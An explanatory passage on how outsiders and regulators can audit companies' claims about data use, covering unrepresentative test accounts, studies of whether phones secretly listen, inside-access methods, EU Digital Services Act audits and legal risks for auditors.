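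Adding test accounts won't help if they differ systematically from real users' accounts. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this kind of mismatch can distort a fairness audit. The researchers trained a model on Californians to predict who earns more than $50,000, then compared the shares of men and women for whom it predicted a high income. Among Californians, the two shares differed by 0.01. When the researchers used people from other states, their estimate of this difference was off by 0.13 on average. With data from any of six states, including Utah and Wyoming, an auditor would have reached the wrong conclusion about whether the model was fair. The same mismatch can hide data use, for instance if every test account is new and the company draws on old messages only for customers with years of history.

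Software may also behave differently when it detects a test. Researchers who study phone apps sometimes run them on real phones because an app can recognize a simulated one. A social network might likewise leave accounts that look automated out of its normal ad targeting.

Companies can withdraw the features a test relies on. Facebook removed the reach estimates that had exposed its use of phone numbers. Lau and colleagues report that major providers increasingly restrict or disable log probabilities, which most tests for whether a model was trained on particular data need. A provider can also deliberately obscure the signal an auditor is looking for.

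### Do phones listen to conversations?

Many people believe their phones listen to them and advertisers use what the phones hear. In a May 2019 survey, 43% of US smartphone owners thought their phone recorded them without permission, according to Consumer Reports' *Is your smartphone secretly listening to you?*. Several teams have looked for such listening and found none, but their tests could have missed some forms of it.

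*Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018) looked for apps that sent recordings off the phone. The researchers collected 17,260 Android apps, 43.8% of which asked for permission to record audio, and ran 9,100 of them, chosen mainly because they could access the camera, microphone or screen. A program tapped at random in each app for up to 16 minutes on a real phone. The researchers decrypted the outgoing traffic and searched it for the byte sequences that mark the start of an image, video or audio file. They had also stored two photos, a video and an audio clip on every phone to catch apps that upload existing files.

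They found 21 cases of apps sending out images or video, and counted 12 as leaks. The delivery app GoPuff, for example, sent a video of the user's screen to an analytics company. They found no case of an app sending out audio.

If the search for audio files detected every upload, finding none among 9,100 apps would put the share of apps that upload recordings below about one in 3,000, by the rule of three. But when the researchers tried it on apps that they knew used the microphone, it missed Shazam, Hound and Robin. Shazam, which identifies songs, sent what looked like a fingerprint of the sound instead of a recording. Hound and Robin, which are voice assistants, turned speech into text on the phone and sent the text. A rate across thousands of apps is also the wrong measure if the suspicion is about one or two apps that nearly everybody has.

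Pan and colleagues also did not examine what apps do in the background, test iPhones, or reach the parts of an app that require a login. They acknowledged these limits, but *Is My Phone Listening in?* (Kröger and Raschke, 2019) points out that some news headlines still treated the study as a refutation.

In 2019, the security company Wandera tested whether playing pet food commercials near phones led to pet food ads on them. According to the BBC's *Why phones that secretly listen to us are a myth*, its researchers put a Samsung phone and an iPhone in a room where the commercials played for 30 minutes, and an identical pair in a silent room. They opened apps such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube with full permissions, then looked for pet food ads. They did this on three days and found none on the phones that had been near the commercials.

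This experiment had a control group, which most home experiments lack, but it used only four phones. With one phone of each type in each room, there were four possible ways to assign them, so even if both phones in the noisy room had shown pet food ads and neither of the others had, a permutation test could not have given a p-value below 1/4. Finding no pet food ads on two phones also doesn't rule out listening that affects only some people or takes longer than three days to influence ads.

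Wandera's measurements of data use are more informative. Help Net Security's *Is your smartphone secretly listening to you?* reports that Wandera's engineers found the apps used much less data in half an hour than voice assistants did. This is good evidence against constantly recording and uploading audio, but poor evidence against sending transcripts. Half an hour of speech contains about 4,500 words, or roughly 27 kilobytes of text, while even heavily compressed audio would take several megabytes. In the traffic that Pan and colleagues recorded, 99.81% of requests were no larger than 100 kilobytes, so a transcript would not have stood out by its size.

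Kröger and Raschke describe how an app could listen using even fewer resources. It could record only at certain times, or wait for words that suggest interest, such as "love", and analyze only the next few seconds. They also cite experiments in which researchers recognized some spoken words from a phone's motion sensors, which apps could use without permission at the time. Those experiments used loudspeakers and small sets of words, so they fall far short of showing that an app could follow a conversation this way. Kröger and Raschke conclude that nobody has disproved the suspicion, but they don't estimate how likely it is to be true.

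Researchers can catch covert use of the microphone when they know what to look for. Pan and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found 234 Android apps that listened constantly for inaudible ultrasonic signals played in shops or on websites. The apps used these signals for tracking and were not listening for speech.

Constant recording by ordinary apps is therefore very unlikely. Selective listening is possible, but there is no good evidence for it. *Is my phone listening to me?*, from the digital rights group EFF, offers a simpler explanation for uncannily relevant ads: data brokers and advertising platforms already know enough about people to make good guesses. Smart speakers differ somewhat, because Iqbal and colleagues cite earlier research showing that they sometimes start recording when nobody has addressed them.

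Cox Media Group sold a service called Active Listening, which it claimed could target ads using conversations picked up by smart devices. In May 2026 the FTC alleged that the service used no voice data, and that Cox and two smaller firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The three agreed to pay a total of $930,000, and the FTC made the settlement with Cox final in August, as The Desk (2026) reported. An outsider who tested for voice-based ads and found none could not have told whether the service used no voice data or the test was too weak to detect it. But the FTC can demand a company's records and question its staff.

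### What inside access adds

In a 2024 paper on AI audits, Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can mislead because auditors see only how a system responds to the inputs they try. Access to a model's weights allows stronger tests. Access to code, documents and data lets auditors examine how the company built the system and decide what to test. For checking promises about data, these records are usually more useful than the weights, which contain no list of the data used to train them.

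An auditor with access inside a company could also send the same ad request twice from the same starting point, once with a user's private messages and once without. Outsiders can only approximate this comparison with random assignment. Repeating it for a random sample of real users would also address the problem of unrepresentative test accounts.

Internal logs can show which programs read a dataset and when. If complete logs show that the advertising system never read the message database, they rule out direct use for every user and region. But the auditor must also trace data through other systems. For example, one program might read the messages for spam filtering and produce a list of topics, which the advertising system then reads. The advertising system's logs would show only a request for topics.

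An auditor who searches training records for a particular letter should look for altered copies too, since a model can learn a text from near-duplicates. The auditor also needs some assurance that the company has handed over all of those records.

Courts can compel a company to provide records. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors, Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling described how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. No membership test could have established where the files came from. In September 2025, a federal jury found that Google had violated users' privacy by collecting data about their app activity after they had switched off a tracking setting, and awarded them about $425 million. But lawsuits are slow, and much of the evidence often stays confidential. When a company shows its evidence only to the other side's lawyer, as LinkedIn did, the public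 can't check it.

Researchers in the EU can also use Article 40 of the Digital Services Act to ask a national regulator to require data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The rules for access to non-public data took effect in October 2025. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, and their research must concern systemic risks, which include risks to privacy. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets. Researchers could use this route to study whether a large social network uses sensitive data for ads, but it won't help a person who wants to know what happened to one deleted chat.

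Sharing such data can itself endanger users' privacy. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the platform run its model on its own users' records and give the auditor a protected version of the results. One way to protect them is to add random errors. For a yes-or-no field, the platform might keep the true value 75% of the time and flip it otherwise. If 40% of the released values are "yes", the auditor can find the true share *q* by solving

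0.75*q* + 0.25(1 − *q*) = 0.40

which gives 30%, although the auditor can't be sure of any one person's answer. This removes the bias from unrepresentative test inputs. But the company prepares the data, so a dishonest one could prepare misleading data, which makes the scheme better suited to measuring fairness than to investigating a suspected lie.

A company could reduce the need for trust by publishing a cryptographic hash of its training data before training a model. The hash is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a checker could then confirm that these data produced the model. The checker can repeat parts of the training and look for the temporary improvement in how well a model predicts data it has just trained on. However, small secret additions, such as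 one private letter, are hard to catch with spot checks.

Hardware can provide proof about what happens to data when people use a trained system. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute, an iPhone sends an AI request only to servers that can prove cryptographically that they are running software Apple has published for inspection. Outside experts can check whether that software keeps or reuses requests. This is much stronger evidence than a privacy policy, but it covers only data sent to those servers, and a company may hold other copies elsewhere.

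### Official audits of sensitive ad targeting

The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditors check compliance with Article 26(3), among other rules, which bans ads based on profiling with sensitive data such as health, political opinions or sexual orientation. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined the first public audit reports on four platforms, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

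| Platform | What the auditors relied on | What this could miss |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Advertisers cannot select sensitive categories | Permitted categories that reach the same people |
| Facebook and Instagram | Contracts make advertisers responsible for the data they use | Advertisers who break the contract, and inferences by Meta's own software |
| TikTok | Software blocks ads that use forbidden keywords | Targeting based on behavior |

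None of these checks compares the ads shown to people who differ in a sensitive trait. That matters because removing a trait from a system's inputs may hardly change who sees the ads, as with Facebook's Special Ad Audiences.

Solarova and colleagues also object that each audit used a different standard, so the results can't be compared. The auditors mostly used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing staff, which suit systems that change slowly. In the parts of the law that the researchers studied, KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that it lacked evidence. The other platforms' auditors faced similar difficulties but gave positive conclusions. If this pattern continues, auditors will have a reason to hide their doubts.

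Relying on a platform's own explanations can also be risky. The researchers cite a study in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

The researchers read only the public versions of the reports, so their criticism may overlook more thorough tests described in the confidential annexes. Later audits may also be better. The researchers want auditors to use simulated accounts as well, which would address the main weakness by letting auditors observe what a platform does in practice.

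However, they misread a null result in their example of such a test. They propose comparing the personalized ads shown to minors and adults, and concluding that a platform profiles minors if minors don't see significantly fewer. With only a few accounts, a real difference might not reach significance, so a platform that fully obeyed the law could easily fail. A fairer test would give minors' accounts randomly chosen interests and check whether their ads follow those interests. An auditor could test Article 26(3) the same way, by randomly assigning accounts a sensitive interest.

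### Legal risks for auditors

An auditor without inside access usually needs fake accounts, which most large platforms forbid. The platform can close them and may sue for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political ads.

Researchers in the United States now face less risk of prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In 2020, in a case brought by researchers who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination, a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the act. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. In 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would not charge people under the act for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and a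 study of advertising may not count as security research.

Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler warn in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) that researchers have paid too little attention to fraud laws, which these changes leave in place. The federal wire fraud law covers schemes to obtain money or property through false statements sent electronically. An auditor who only looks at ads is very different from an ordinary fraudster, but false names, invented birth dates and disguised locations are all false statements. Clicking on ads adds to the risk because it can cost advertisers money, so auditors have a legal as well as a statistical reason to avoid it.

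Identity checks can add a legal obstacle. Xiao and colleagues became interested in this problem while planning a study of online age verification, in which participants would have worn disguises and shown various ID cards. They took care to avoid unauthorized access to any system, but the study still required false information, and using a fake or altered government ID can be a crime. An auditor testing promises about minors may face the same obstacle if a platform requires identification before it treats an account as an adult's.
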